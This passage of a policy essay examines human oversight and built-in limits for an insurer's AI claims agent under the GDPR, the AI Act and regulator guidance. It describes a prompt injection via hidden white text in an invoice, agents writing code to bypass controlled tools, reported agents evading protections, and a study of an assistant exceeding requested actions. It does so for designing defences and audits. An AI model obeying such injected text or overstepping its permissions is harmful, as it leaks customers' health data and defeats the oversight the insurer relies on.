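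Baum and Laux also point to a conflict between the roles of approver and overseer. An approver is part of the process, which keeps her engaged and familiar with it but may deprive her of the critical distance that oversight needs. A handler who has to get 62 files out by evening is badly placed to ask whether the files should be reaching her in this form. Where one person has to fill both roles, they suggest adding an independent overseer who reviews overall patterns. At the insurer, a supervisor without a caseload could watch both the handlers and the agent. On 3 March, she would have seen one account approving a decision every 2.4 seconds and could have held back that evening's letters.

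This argument, however, compares a good supervisor with a bad approver. In practice Article 22 requires more than its wording, because the joint guidelines of 2018 require actual influence on the result, and Uber's two reviewers did not meet that standard. The handler who spent nine minutes on the knee operation was an approver too, and a good one. The AI Act's article on human oversight also includes prior approval. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) generally bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Baum and Laux state that they do not aim to interpret the Act's terms. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no measurements of how supervisors and approvers perform.

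Supervision also has a legal limit. A person who watches totals takes no part in refusing a particular claim, so the refusal still rests solely on automated processing, and the insurer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). This limit does not apply to the other 9,500 requests, for which supervision is probably the best evidence of human control that the insurer can afford.

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, give a reason to value that evidence under the GDPR too. Writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, they treat human intervention less as an individual right than as a procedure that helps controllers comply and show that they comply. They add that human intervention will not work without wider governance, and propose using impact assessments to evaluate it throughout the system's life. On this reading,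 the accountability rule in Article 5(2) gives a regulator good reason to ask how the insurer supervises its agent, even where none of the agent's decisions falls under Article 22.

### What makes a supervisor effective

A person watching a system on a screen may have no real control over it. Much of the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) is a list of mistaken assumptions that organisations make about such people and the systems they watch. One is that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. A system may carry on even when it detects high uncertainty, particularly if its developers gave it no way to pass the case to a person. Another assumption is that operators know when to step in, although many organisations never give them a protocol.

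The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from academic work. The operator needs a means of intervening, sufficient information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The Spanish and Dutch authorities also ask for the first three. An organisation's targets are often a good guide to its operators' intentions. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that reclaimed supposed overpayments from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices. Many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. If the insurer paid its supervisor a bonus for keeping the agent running, a regulator would have reason to doubt her willingness to stop it.

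Privacy regulators agreed on a similar list in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (September 2025). Canada's privacy commissioner submitted the text, the EDPS and the French, Irish, Belgian and Bulgarian authorities were among the co-sponsors, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution adds two considerations to the familiar ones of authority, expertise, resources and timing, namely whether the overseer's role is clear and how the organisation evaluates her. A clear role means she knows whether she is assessing a decision, accepting or rejecting a recommendation, or weighing the system's output as one input among many. The regulators want organisations to evaluate overseers on their diligence, not on how the decision turned out. That would protect an operator at the insurer who halted the agent over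 a suspicious run of refunds that proved to be the backlog from a public holiday.

In the resolution, the regulators accept that decisions may come at a scale and speed that make it impracticable to monitor each one, and suggest that organisations then consider alternatives such as analysing samples. Their remarks on timing make sampling harder to rely on.

### When the harm cannot be undone

The Global Privacy Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful or effective if recourse is available only after a person has experienced the effects of a decision. Although a later review can correct an underpaid refund, it cannot undo the disclosure of a diagnosis in a letter.

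AESIA also advises against after-the-fact intervention in high-risk cases, because the effect on people's rights may be hard to reverse. It usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. Its objection is weaker against live supervision. AESIA uses "human on the loop" for intervention afterwards, whereas Baum and Laux also include people who watch in real time and can step in before an output takes effect. For them, oversight is live if the person can still intervene before the output takes effect, however much time has passed.

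The insurer can give a supervisor time to intervene by delaying some actions. Suppose it holds every letter that contains health data for two hours while she checks the queue for recently changed addresses or recipients other than the customer. Letters go out unless she stops them, so she does not have to approve each one. Most customers would not notice that their letter left at four instead of two. But a delay does not suit every action, because a traveller who needs the insurer to guarantee a hospital bill cannot wait two hours.

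Live supervision also depends on the person staying alert while almost nothing happens. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The EDPS recounts that investigators found the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone, and that Uber's system did not do enough to detect or prevent such distraction. It also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it works. She called this "an impossible task". An operator at the insurer who has seen no real alert for three weeks is in much the same position as the driver, although she can do less damage by looking away.

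### Evidence from the EDPS checklist

In May 2026 the EDPS turned its analysis into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a list of controls that EU institutions can use to assess their own arrangements. Several items would produce records that a regulator could examine.

One group concerns workload. Operators should have a maximum quota per shift and no other tasks while overseeing the system. Those who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions should also have cool-down periods. The EDPS sets no figure for the quota. The insurer could show its own quota, its rota and the number of files or alerts each person handled, especially on the busiest days.

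The EDPS says operators should have "stop-the-line" authority, a term borrowed from assembly lines. A formal mechanism should let them pause or halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. A written authorisation is easy to produce and proves little. Better evidence would be a record of actual halts and drills, showing who stopped the agent, when, the last action that went through, and how that person's managers responded. If the insurer has never had to halt its agent, a drill at a quiet time would at least show that the stop mechanism works.

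The EDPS also wants organisations to record and analyse every override. AESIA would have the system log both the action it proposed or carried out and the one the person finally chose, so that an auditor can see what the person changed. The Global Privacy Assembly adds that overseers should document their decisions, especially when they reject the system's output. DLA Piper notes that a low override rate is ambiguous on its own.

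Another item is the operators' average reaction time, which can hide a long delay. If an operator handles nineteen alerts in a minute each and takes two hours over the twentieth, her average is about seven minutes. That looks acceptable, but the agent completes some 830 requests during those two hours. The insurer should therefore keep the time for each alert, including alerts that nobody answered.

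The EDPS also wants screens to mask sensitive data that a reviewer does not need. Supervision is itself a use of personal data, and a reviewer who checks a tenth of the insurer's requests will open about 20 involving health information every day. A controller that collects more evidence of oversight usually has to let more people see its customers' files.

The EDPS describes the checklist as an aid to reflection and improvement, and says it is not designed as a formal compliance assessment tool. The checklist also does not determine where the law requires human oversight. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, but DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond them, including for insurers that use models to sort claims. A regulator could not treat an insurer's unticked box as an infringement, but it could use the checklist to decide what to ask the insurer.

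### What a daily sample finds

The EDPS recommends sampling decision logs at a defined rate and gives 10 per cent as an example. For the insurer, that means 1,000 of its 10,000 requests a day. If the agent gets one request in 1,000 wrong, or about ten a day, and the insurer samples at random, the probability that all 1,000 sampled requests are correct is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. On more than one day in three, therefore, even a reviewer who catches every error in the sample would find none, although about ten customers had received a wrong result.

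Over five days, the chance of at least one error in the samples rises to more than 99 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reliable way to learn that the agent makes mistakes, but it misses nine out of ten of the customers affected. Finding one mistake helps the insurer trace the others only if they share a cause, such as the agent misreading one clinic's invoices.

If the insurer checked a sample of 1,000 cases and found no errors, it could be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about three in 1,000, which still allows for up to about 30 wrong results a day.

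If the insurer samples 10 per cent of its cases, it must check 1,000 a day. At six minutes each, that takes 100 hours and 16 reviewers, twice as many as it needs to approve all 500 consequential decisions in advance. Checking 100 cases would take fewer than two reviewers, but the sample would contain an error on only about one day in ten. The chance that a sample contains an error depends far more on the number of cases checked than on the percentage. An employer that takes 200 decisions a day and samples 10 per cent checks 20, so at the same error rate its sample would contain an error on about 2 per cent of days.

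A purely random sample of 1,000 cases would also include too few of the insurer's high-risk cases, because only about 50 would be consequential decisions. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS suggests checking a larger share of high-risk cases and of those where the system's confidence is low, and using samples diverse enough to reveal whether some groups fare worse. The insurer could check 300 of the 500 consequential decisions and 700 of the other requests. To estimate the overall error rate, it would have to weight each group by its share of all requests, or the consequential decisions would count too heavily.

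### Fourteen out of twenty

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. The insurer can plant errors to measure how many she does recognise. The EDPS recommends regularly injecting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. The Global Privacy Assembly calls this method "secret shopping". Airport software similarly adds images of fictional threats to X-ray screens at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them.

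Suppose a reviewer at the insurer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70 per cent. With only 20 errors, the 95 per cent interval for her true catch rate runs from about 48 to 85 per cent by the Wilson method, a standard method for proportions. She might miss half of all errors or only one in seven. A colleague who catches 17 of 20 has an interval from 64 to 95 per cent, so the insurer cannot tell from this test which of the two is better. A regulator should be wary of a file that presents either score as proof that review works.

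Larger tests narrow the range. With 140 catches out of 200, it is 63 to 76 per cent. If each of the eight handlers receives one seeded error a day, the insurer reaches 200 after 25 working days, and the reviews take 48 minutes a day. This measures the team as a whole, and collecting as much evidence about a single handler would take 200 working days.

The catch rate also affects what the insurer can conclude from its samples. If the reviewer recognises 70 per cent of the errors in the 1,000 daily cases, she finds at least one on about half of all days, compared with 63 per cent of days if she recognised every error. At the two ends of the interval for her catch rate, the figure is 38 and 57 per cent.

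The result also applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A reviewer may spot an invoice for €45,000 instead of €4,500 and still overlook a surgeon's second report that the agent never opened. The insurer would do better to plant copies of mistakes the agent has made.

Regulators disagree about where to run such tests. AESIA would confine its "forced error" mode to test environments with realistic cases, because in live operation it could induce a real error. The EDPS allows injected errors as long as they do not affect individuals or impair the operators' work. Reviewers who know that they are in a test will probably concentrate harder than usual, but a planted refusal that goes unnoticed in live operation could reach a real patient. The insurer can avoid most of that danger by planting complete files for fictional customers and blocking payments and letters for them.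 It would then have to remove those files from its statistics.

### An agent that needs constant correction

The EDPS checklist qualifies all these measures by treating a system's design as deficient if the system needs frequent human intervention to function correctly or avoid harm. It says the organisation should not put such a system into production until it has properly mitigated the risks. The EDPS does not specify how much intervention counts as frequent. The Global Privacy Assembly likewise holds that oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system.

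Suppose the insurer's agent starts paying the wrong people three times a week, and each time its supervisor halts payments within a minute and fully documents the halt. Her records would be strong evidence that a person controls the agent, but a regulator could still ask why the agent has access to the payment tool at all.

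## The view that built-in limits protect better than human watchers

People who hold this view point out that nobody needs to watch what an agent pays if it has no access to the payment tool. They want the insurer to decide in advance what its agent cannot do, and to use people only where no such limit is possible. A technical limit applies to all 80,000 actions a day, at any hour, and the person who sets it can take a week to think about it. A limit also needs no extra reader, so an agent can use a diagnosis that no employee ever sees. The AEPD counts this among the ways in which agents could protect people better than manual work does.

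### Two duties in the GDPR

Article 25(1) GDPR requires the controller to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to put the data protection principles into effect, both when it chooses its means of processing and while it processes the data. Which measures are appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people. Article 25(2) requires the controller to use, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. An insurer would have trouble justifying a default that lets its AI agent open every customer's file to settle one refund.

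The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing, so the duty covers which agent the controller chooses and how it configures that agent. The agency wants an agent designed to "respect privacy even when acting autonomously without direct human supervision".

Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, including protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and alteration. It also binds processors, so a supplier running the agent for the insurer has the same duty. Article 32(1)(d) lists a process for regularly testing whether the measures work.

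The best legal argument for putting limits first is that both articles apply to all 10,000 of the insurer's daily requests, while Article 22 concerns only the 500 consequential decisions. However, neither article ranks limits above people. A human check is an organisational measure, and the word "appropriate" leaves the controller a good deal of choice.

### Limits on one refund

Most of these limits follow from least privilege, the principle that every user of a system gets only the access that the task requires. For example, when the customer with the €240 physiotherapy invoice sends her email, the insurer's system could issue the agent a digital key that opens only her record, her policy and her earlier claims, and that expires when the request closes. If something goes wrong during the request, the agent can reach only her data.

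The agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in as a claims handler, the insurer's records will wrongly show that the handler opened the file. The 500 approvals of 3 March all came from one account, and if the agent could use that account, the insurer could not even show that a person had pressed the button. The AEPD would also stop agents from passing privileges to one another unless the organisation has authorised the sequence beforehand. For example, an agent that only checks invoices should not gain the right to pay them because another agent asked it for help.

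A whitelist names the tools an agent may call and blocks all others. For refunds, the insurer's list would include the customer record, the tariff, the payment tool and the letter tool, but no web search and nothing that deletes data. The AEPD suggests setting a maximum for each kind of processing. An agent that answers questions about regulations, for example, needs no internet access if the organisation has already compiled the current texts. The list also blocks calls to nonexistent services, which language models sometimes invent. The insurer can also restrict the values the agent enters in each tool, for instance by letting it pay only into the bank account on file and never more than the invoice amount.

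A step limit caps the number of actions per request. The refund takes eight actions, so the insurer might stop the agent after twenty and pass the file to a person. This would catch an agent that keeps reopening the same policy. A cap of eight would be too strict, because an agent that had to check the invoice twice would fail.

Automatic cut-offs respond to patterns across requests. The AEPD calls them circuit breakers and mentions mass access to data as a trigger. The insurer's agent normally opens about seven customers' files a minute, and a breaker could halt it at 30 a minute. If a fault made the agent copy 50 records a second, the breaker would trip within the first second, while an operator who needed four minutes to react would stop it only after 12,000 records had been copied. A slow leak is harder to catch, because an agent that exposes one extra record per request stays under the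 threshold and still exposes 10,000 records a day. A key that opens only one customer's file protects better against this kind of leak than the breaker does.

The insurer can undo some mistakes. It could keep a customer's previous address for 30 days after the agent changes it, in case the change is wrong. It cannot recall a posted letter, but it could put the letter in the customer's online account instead and withdraw it before the customer opens it. Customers without an account would still get paper letters.

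Finally, the insurer can set the agent's autonomy according to risk. The agent might settle refunds below €250 alone, ask the customer to confirm a new bank account, and propose refusals but not issue them. The AEPD also describes a compromise in which people fix the order of the subtasks in code and the model works out the details of each. With that design, the agent could not start the payment step until it had checked the tariff.

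How well built-in limits protect data depends on where they are placed. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out that an instruction such as "never email customer data without approval" makes a breach less likely but cannot prevent one. They also distrust checks within the agent's own code, because an agent that can write programs could write one that sends email directly, bypassing the controlled mail tool. The insurer should therefore build its limits into the database, the payment system and the mail server. It can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with only the commands and network connections the insurer has authorised.

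### The Rule of 2

Limits like these can all work as designed and still let an attacker through. Suppose a man who knows a customer's policy number emails a PDF invoice in her name, from his own address, and asks for a reply by email. White text on the white page tells the agent to include her full claims history. A claims handler would not see that line, but a language model receives it with the rest of the text and may follow it, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent would stay within its limits, because the key for this request gives access to her claims, the whitelist allows replies to the sender, and the task takes fewer than twenty steps.

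The AEPD's guide of February 2026 gives a rule of thumb, the "Rule of 2", that an agent should not combine input the organisation does not control, access to sensitive information, and the ability to act automatically. If one of the three is missing, an attack fails because no hostile instruction arrives, the agent has nothing worth stealing, or the data cannot leave without a person's approval. The insurer's agent has all three: it reads whatever people send, opens health records, and pays and writes on its own. The insurer can remove any one of them, but some would be much harder to give up than others.

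The insurer could control the input by replacing email with an online form that has fixed fields for the amount, the date and the type of treatment. If 4,000 of the 10,000 daily requests still arrived as emails or letters, staff would have to handle those. At six minutes each, that would take 64 people a total of 400 hours a day. Invoices and medical letters are also free text. A separate program without any tools could extract a few fields from them and pass only those to the agent, but the agent would then not see details such as a surgeon's explanation of why an operation could not wait.

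The insurer could keep sensitive information from its agent by sending the 200 health-related requests to handlers, which needs 20 hours a day and four people. This looks cheap, but the insurer has to recognise a health-related email before its agent reads it. A sorting program that can only return "health" or "other" would do, because it can't take any other action. The other 9,800 files would still contain bank details and home addresses. If those count as sensitive too, the agent would have almost no work left and the cost would be far higher.

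Alternatively, the insurer could require a person to release every payment and letter the agent prepares. At 30 seconds per request, this takes 83 hours and 14 people. In 30 seconds, a reviewer would probably notice a claims history being sent to a strange email address, but would not notice that the agent had applied the wrong clause of the policy. Checking the clause as well would take six minutes per request and 160 people, which would leave little reason to use an agent.

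Splitting the work between two agents, one that reads the mail and another that opens the files, avoids the choice only if the first passes on fixed fields. If it passes on a free-text summary, an instruction hidden in the mail can reach the second agent.

The guide is not law, so an agent that breaks the Rule of 2 does not automatically breach the GDPR. But if the insurer's agent has all three properties, a regulator could usefully ask under Article 32 what safeguard the insurer uses instead. One reasonable answer would be that the agent replies only to the address on file. The agent would still act automatically, so on a strict reading the insurer would still break the rule, but the man with the invoice would receive nothing.

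### A letter to the wrong spouse

An agent can cause harm without an attacker and without taking a forbidden step. Suppose a couple separate but keep a joint health policy, and the husband asks what the insurer has paid this year. To answer him, the agent must open the policy. It then opens the claims, which include his wife's psychotherapy, and sends a summary to his address on file. The agent is allowed to take each of these steps, but together they disclose her treatment to him.

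Kaptein and colleagues argue that the breaches organisations worry about often come from a sequence of actions that are usually harmless on their own. In their example, an agent reads a database and then sends an external email, which may now carry confidential data out of the company. Access control cannot separate good uses of these two permissions from bad ones, because it ignores what the agent did before. A filter that checks each email for identity numbers or similar content can also miss the breach.

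They propose judging each action in the light of the steps before it. Before the agent acts, a component outside it computes

p = f(agent, steps so far, proposed next action, state of the organisation)

where p is the probability that the action would violate a rule. The function is deterministic, so the same four inputs always give the same p. Ordinary access control is the special case in which f ignores the steps so far. The fourth input matters when several agents work together. Their example is a bank whose advisory agent has seen confidential deal data and then gives a task to a trading agent, although neither breaks a rule by itself.

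The insurer's rule could be that once an agent has opened one person's health data, p = 1 for any message to somebody else. In the husband's case, the agent would have opened his wife's claims before proposing a letter to him, so the component would block the letter and send the file to a handler. It would also block the answer to every mother who claims for her child's treatment. The insurer would need an exception for parents that leaves out those whom a court has barred from seeing the child's records. Both the exception and its limit depend on the insurer having the right family details on file.

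Some rules give a probability of violation instead of a clear yes or no. If the function assigns a probability of 0.02 to each of 50 letters a day, the insurer should expect one violation a day and has to decide whether to accept that. The figure of 0.02 would be a guess until somebody compared it with real outcomes, and Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy list this calibration among their open problems. Kaptein and Khan list a company, Kyvvu B.V., as an affiliation. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its argument about sequences is still convincing because anyone can check the example. The paper does not show whether an organisation can write and maintain enough of these rules in practice.

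Kaptein and colleagues would use human approval as one of the responses such a component can call for. They object that, besides the familiar problem of too many requests, the agent may already have done the damage in steps it took before asking. They also warn that constraints can push an agent onto routes nobody anticipated. If the insurer blocks the summary letter, the agent might try to answer the husband by correcting his online statement, so the rule also has to cover the tool that makes those corrections.

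### The British expectations

The UK is outside the EU, and EU regulators cannot rely on British guidance as law. But the UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left, and has since amended it, so the ICO works with similar concepts. On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agentic AI and set out its current expectations. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises those expectations.

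The ICO expects the level of autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, backed by permissions, guardrails and approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent can do with personal data. Organisations also need a clear way to identify when an agent is operating, so the ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose, permissions and capabilities. For the insurer, an entry might name the head of claims as owner, refunds as the purpose, and €1,000 as the amount above which a handler must approve. A regulator could then ask the head of claims why the figure is €1,000, whereas without a register the question might go to the supplier.

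Permissions may also affect who is responsible. According to Legal 500, the ICO thinks that decisions about permissions and access controls may show that an organisation is determining the means of processing, and so is a controller. A supplier that sets the permissions of the insurer's agent and will not let the insurer change them could therefore share the insurer's duties under UK law.

The ICO also says that an agent's ability to find a new purpose for personal information does not make that purpose compatible with the original one. If the claims agent identified a customer who had recovered from knee surgery and passed her name to a colleague selling travel cover, the insurer could not defend this by saying that the agent had found the new use. A limit on where claims data may go would prevent the transfer.

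People who favour limits can cite the ICO's expectations, but the ICO also wants humans at "critical moments", and reviewers with the training and authority to change the outcome. It cautiously describes least-privilege access, limits on tools and approval for high-risk actions as emerging approaches. Legal 500 adds that the ICO had made enquiries with some frontier AI laboratories after allegations that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed external systems. Limits can fail too, so an organisation that relies on them needs evidence that they work.

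William Malcolm, an executive director of the ICO, took up that point in a statement of 24 November, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). He expects privacy by design and by default, and wants organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance "on an ongoing basis". He was writing about agents that act for consumers, such as one that books a restaurant, but the insurer's agent works for the insurer. The call for evidence closed on 20 November, and guidance is due in spring 2027.

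Data protection authorities have also begun to act together, though so far in general terms. The Global Privacy Assembly, meeting in Brussels in November 2026, adopted a resolution on agentic AI, which Malcolm calls "Privacy-protective agentic AI". Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, sponsored it, and the ICO co-sponsored it. *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*, from the Italian site LSDI, reports that the authorities restated that data protection duties apply to agents and stressed the importance of human supervision. LSDI's *GPA 2026* (2026) reports that more than 200 representatives of authorities from 80 countries took part in the closed sessions.

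The Hong Kong commissioner's office helped draft the resolution. According to a report in the newspaper am730, *私隱專員公署打擊「起底」工作 勇奪全球私隱及資料保障監管機構大獎* (2026), the authorities urge organisations to consider privacy risks when they design or use agents, and encourage developers to look for innovative solutions. The resolution therefore covers both design and supervision, but it does not create new law. The G7's data protection authorities had discussed agents in June but did not issue a joint statement on them, according to Mondaq's *G7 Data Protection And Privacy Authorities Discuss Key Data Protection Issues*.

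### The settings on 3 March

When the regulator asks about 3 March, an insurer that relies on limits would start with the settings in force that day. A table of two or three pages could show which tools the agent could call, which records it could open, how much it could pay and when it had to ask for approval. The table covers all 80,000 actions and contains no customer data. This may be the least intrusive evidence available to a regulator bound by proportionality.

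The table is of little use without a history of changes. Suppose a team leader raised the limit for automatic payments from €1,000 to €5,000 to clear a backlog after a storm, and nobody lowered it again. Without the history, the higher limit would look like a policy rather than a temporary measure. The history should record who made each change, when and why, and who agreed to it. It should also include model updates, because a supplier can change how the agent behaves without changing its permissions. The AEPD wants controllers to decide when an update goes live and to be able to return to the previous version.

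The insurer can also give the regulator its record of blocked attempts. If the system stopped 14 actions on 3 March, the regulator can see that the limits were switched on and what they stopped. Twelve might be letters to parents about their children's treatment, which would show that the insurer's rule is too crude. The other two might be replies to unknown email addresses, which somebody should investigate the same day. These entries name customers, so the insurer cannot keep them for ever. A day with no blocked attempts could mean that the agent behaved well or that the limit was not working.

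Tests can show whether a limit works, but the kind of test depends on the kind of limit. If the payment tool rejects every account that is not on file, the insurer can try a few such accounts with a fictional customer after each change and be fairly sure whether the limit works. If the insurer relies on the model to ignore hidden instructions, it needs many attempts, since the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time. After 300 attacks without a success, it can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in 100 would succeed. At a rate of one in 100, an attacker who sends 100 emails with hidden instructions has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Even the one-in-100 figure is optimistic, because real attackers adapt and may try something the insurer did not test. A regulator should therefore prefer proof that the tool itself blocks the action wherever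 the insurer could have built such a limit.

The AEPD also recommends verifying that the data flows in the finished system match the ones the organisation declared. If the insurer's impact assessment lists six databases and the agent's key gives it access to nine, nobody needs to examine any customer's case to find the problem.

### A refusal that breaks no limit

These limits would not have helped the customer whose knee operation the agent refused over a mistyped invoice. The agent opened the right file with its own identity, called only permitted tools, took eight steps and wrote to the correct address. Limits can block forbidden kinds of action, but they cannot ensure that a permitted refusal is fair. The GDPR gives the customer rights over that decision regardless of the settings.

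People who favour limits have a good reply, that the insurer could remove the agent's ability to refuse claims. The agent could then only approve a claim in full or pass it on, and a person would have to make every refusal. If the agent wrongly paid in full, the insurer would bear the loss rather than the customer. The insurer could also stop the agent from asking for documents more than twice, so that it could not wear down a sick customer with requests. The eight handlers would keep their 500 decisions, and the agent could not bypass them. But the handlers must make those decisions themselves, with the authority, training and time that the Spanish authority asks for. If they sign whatever the agent has prepared, the agent is in effect still making the decisions.

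The reply is weaker for the thousands of small decisions that remain. The rule that sends every claim paid at less than 80 per cent to a handler is also a useful limit. But if the agent misreads the tariff and pays the physiotherapy customer €200 instead of €240, she has received 83 per cent and the rule does not apply. Neither a lower maximum payment nor a shorter whitelist would help. Somebody has to compare her invoice with her policy to find the missing €40.

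## The view that human review often fails, and the experiments behind it

The person who compares the customer's invoice with her policy may also miss the €40. Sceptics of human review agree that somebody should check, but they doubt that an employee who receives a finished, plausible decision will reliably notice its errors. They object when lawmakers assume otherwise.

### How a reviewer can make a bad system look safe

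Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 GDPR does. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably provide any of these three kinds of oversight.

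Green thinks rules that permit an algorithm as long as a person oversees it also do harm, because they let an agency adopt one it could not otherwise defend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence being appealed because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, he says, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair, because a judge's discretion does not make it so.

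Oversight can also shift the blame for a system's errors onto its human reviewers. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him with a suspect. The suppliers and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Green places more of the responsibility on the people who chose the software. The AEPD's warning against putting all the blame on an agent's human supervisor rests on the same point. Proof of oversight can make the problem worse if the insurer records only who signed the refusal of the knee operation, because that mainly documents whom to blame. If it also records that the reviewer had 90 files that day, a regulator can see that the fault may lie with the rota.

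Green was writing about public bodies, though he thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and he argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. A claims handler's task should be easier because she can often look up the answer, such as whether the invoice is for €4,500. But people also miss errors they could have caught by checking.

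### Deferring to the machine

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. At the insurer, a handler might never look for a surgeon's second report because the agent did not mention one. She might also refuse a claim on the agent's advice even though the invoice in front of her shows the customer was insured.

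AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 67 of 560 assessments with advice, they moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, about 7 per cent of the 560. That percentage understates the effect of bad advice, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

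*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate when they received systematically biased AI recommendations. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. The paper also describes a 2026 trial in which doctors working with an AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

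The evidence that human review fails is weaker for professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and could earn more by working faster. All four negative studies used experts on tasks that matched their work. This helps the insurer, whose handlers know claims and are accountable for them. However, handlers with a daily quota also have a reason to rush.

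In the largest experiment here on hiring and lending, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The participants did not simply obey the AI, but they failed as overseers because they followed biased advice as often as fair advice, in 55 per cent of cases. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) first described them as having largely ignored the advice, which fits the figure, since a person who never read the recommendations would still agree with some of them. A fair AI reduced gender bias, and EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. For the insurer, this suggests that correcting a biased agent will achieve more than asking handlers to compensate for it.

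HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, even when that bias was moderate.

Some reviewers do better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate overrode many of the errors made by a risk-prediction tool. Green reports this result although it runs against his argument. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) found no evidence that 1,345 Dutch civil servants followed algorithmic advice selectively when it matched a stereotype. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the researchers suggest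 that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert. If they are right, reviewers may do better when they know how their system has failed before.

### People who watched an agent work

A person who oversees an agent sees completed work that often passes the obvious tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people while an AI agent wrote short programs for them. In two of each participant's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

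Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running the program or questioning the agent. But in 23 tasks these extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. One program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a bill, so a test with only ordinary charges would show the right total. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they misread it, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

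A log of clicks would therefore have shown active reviewers in more than nine tasks out of ten. This weakens one piece of evidence in the knee operation file, because a handler who opened the invoice may have checked the total without comparing the treatment date with the start of the policy.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. That makes time a better sign of careful review than activity. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the defect, so the insurer cannot assume that slower handlers catch twice as many errors.

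Most people who will supervise agents are not programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software jobs supervise a simulated personal assistant during a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. Without approval all seven would have gone ahead, so review did protect the user. But 12 of the 34 let the agent read recent bank transactions, and 12 let it read private messages. Real users might have been stricter, since participants had nothing at stake in the simulation and some of the extra actions looked helpful.

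Human oversight also helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study in which people could watch an agent work and approve or veto its actions. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people who oversaw the agent were better at avoiding manipulative interfaces, but their attention narrowed and the work was more demanding.

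### Developers' figures on approval

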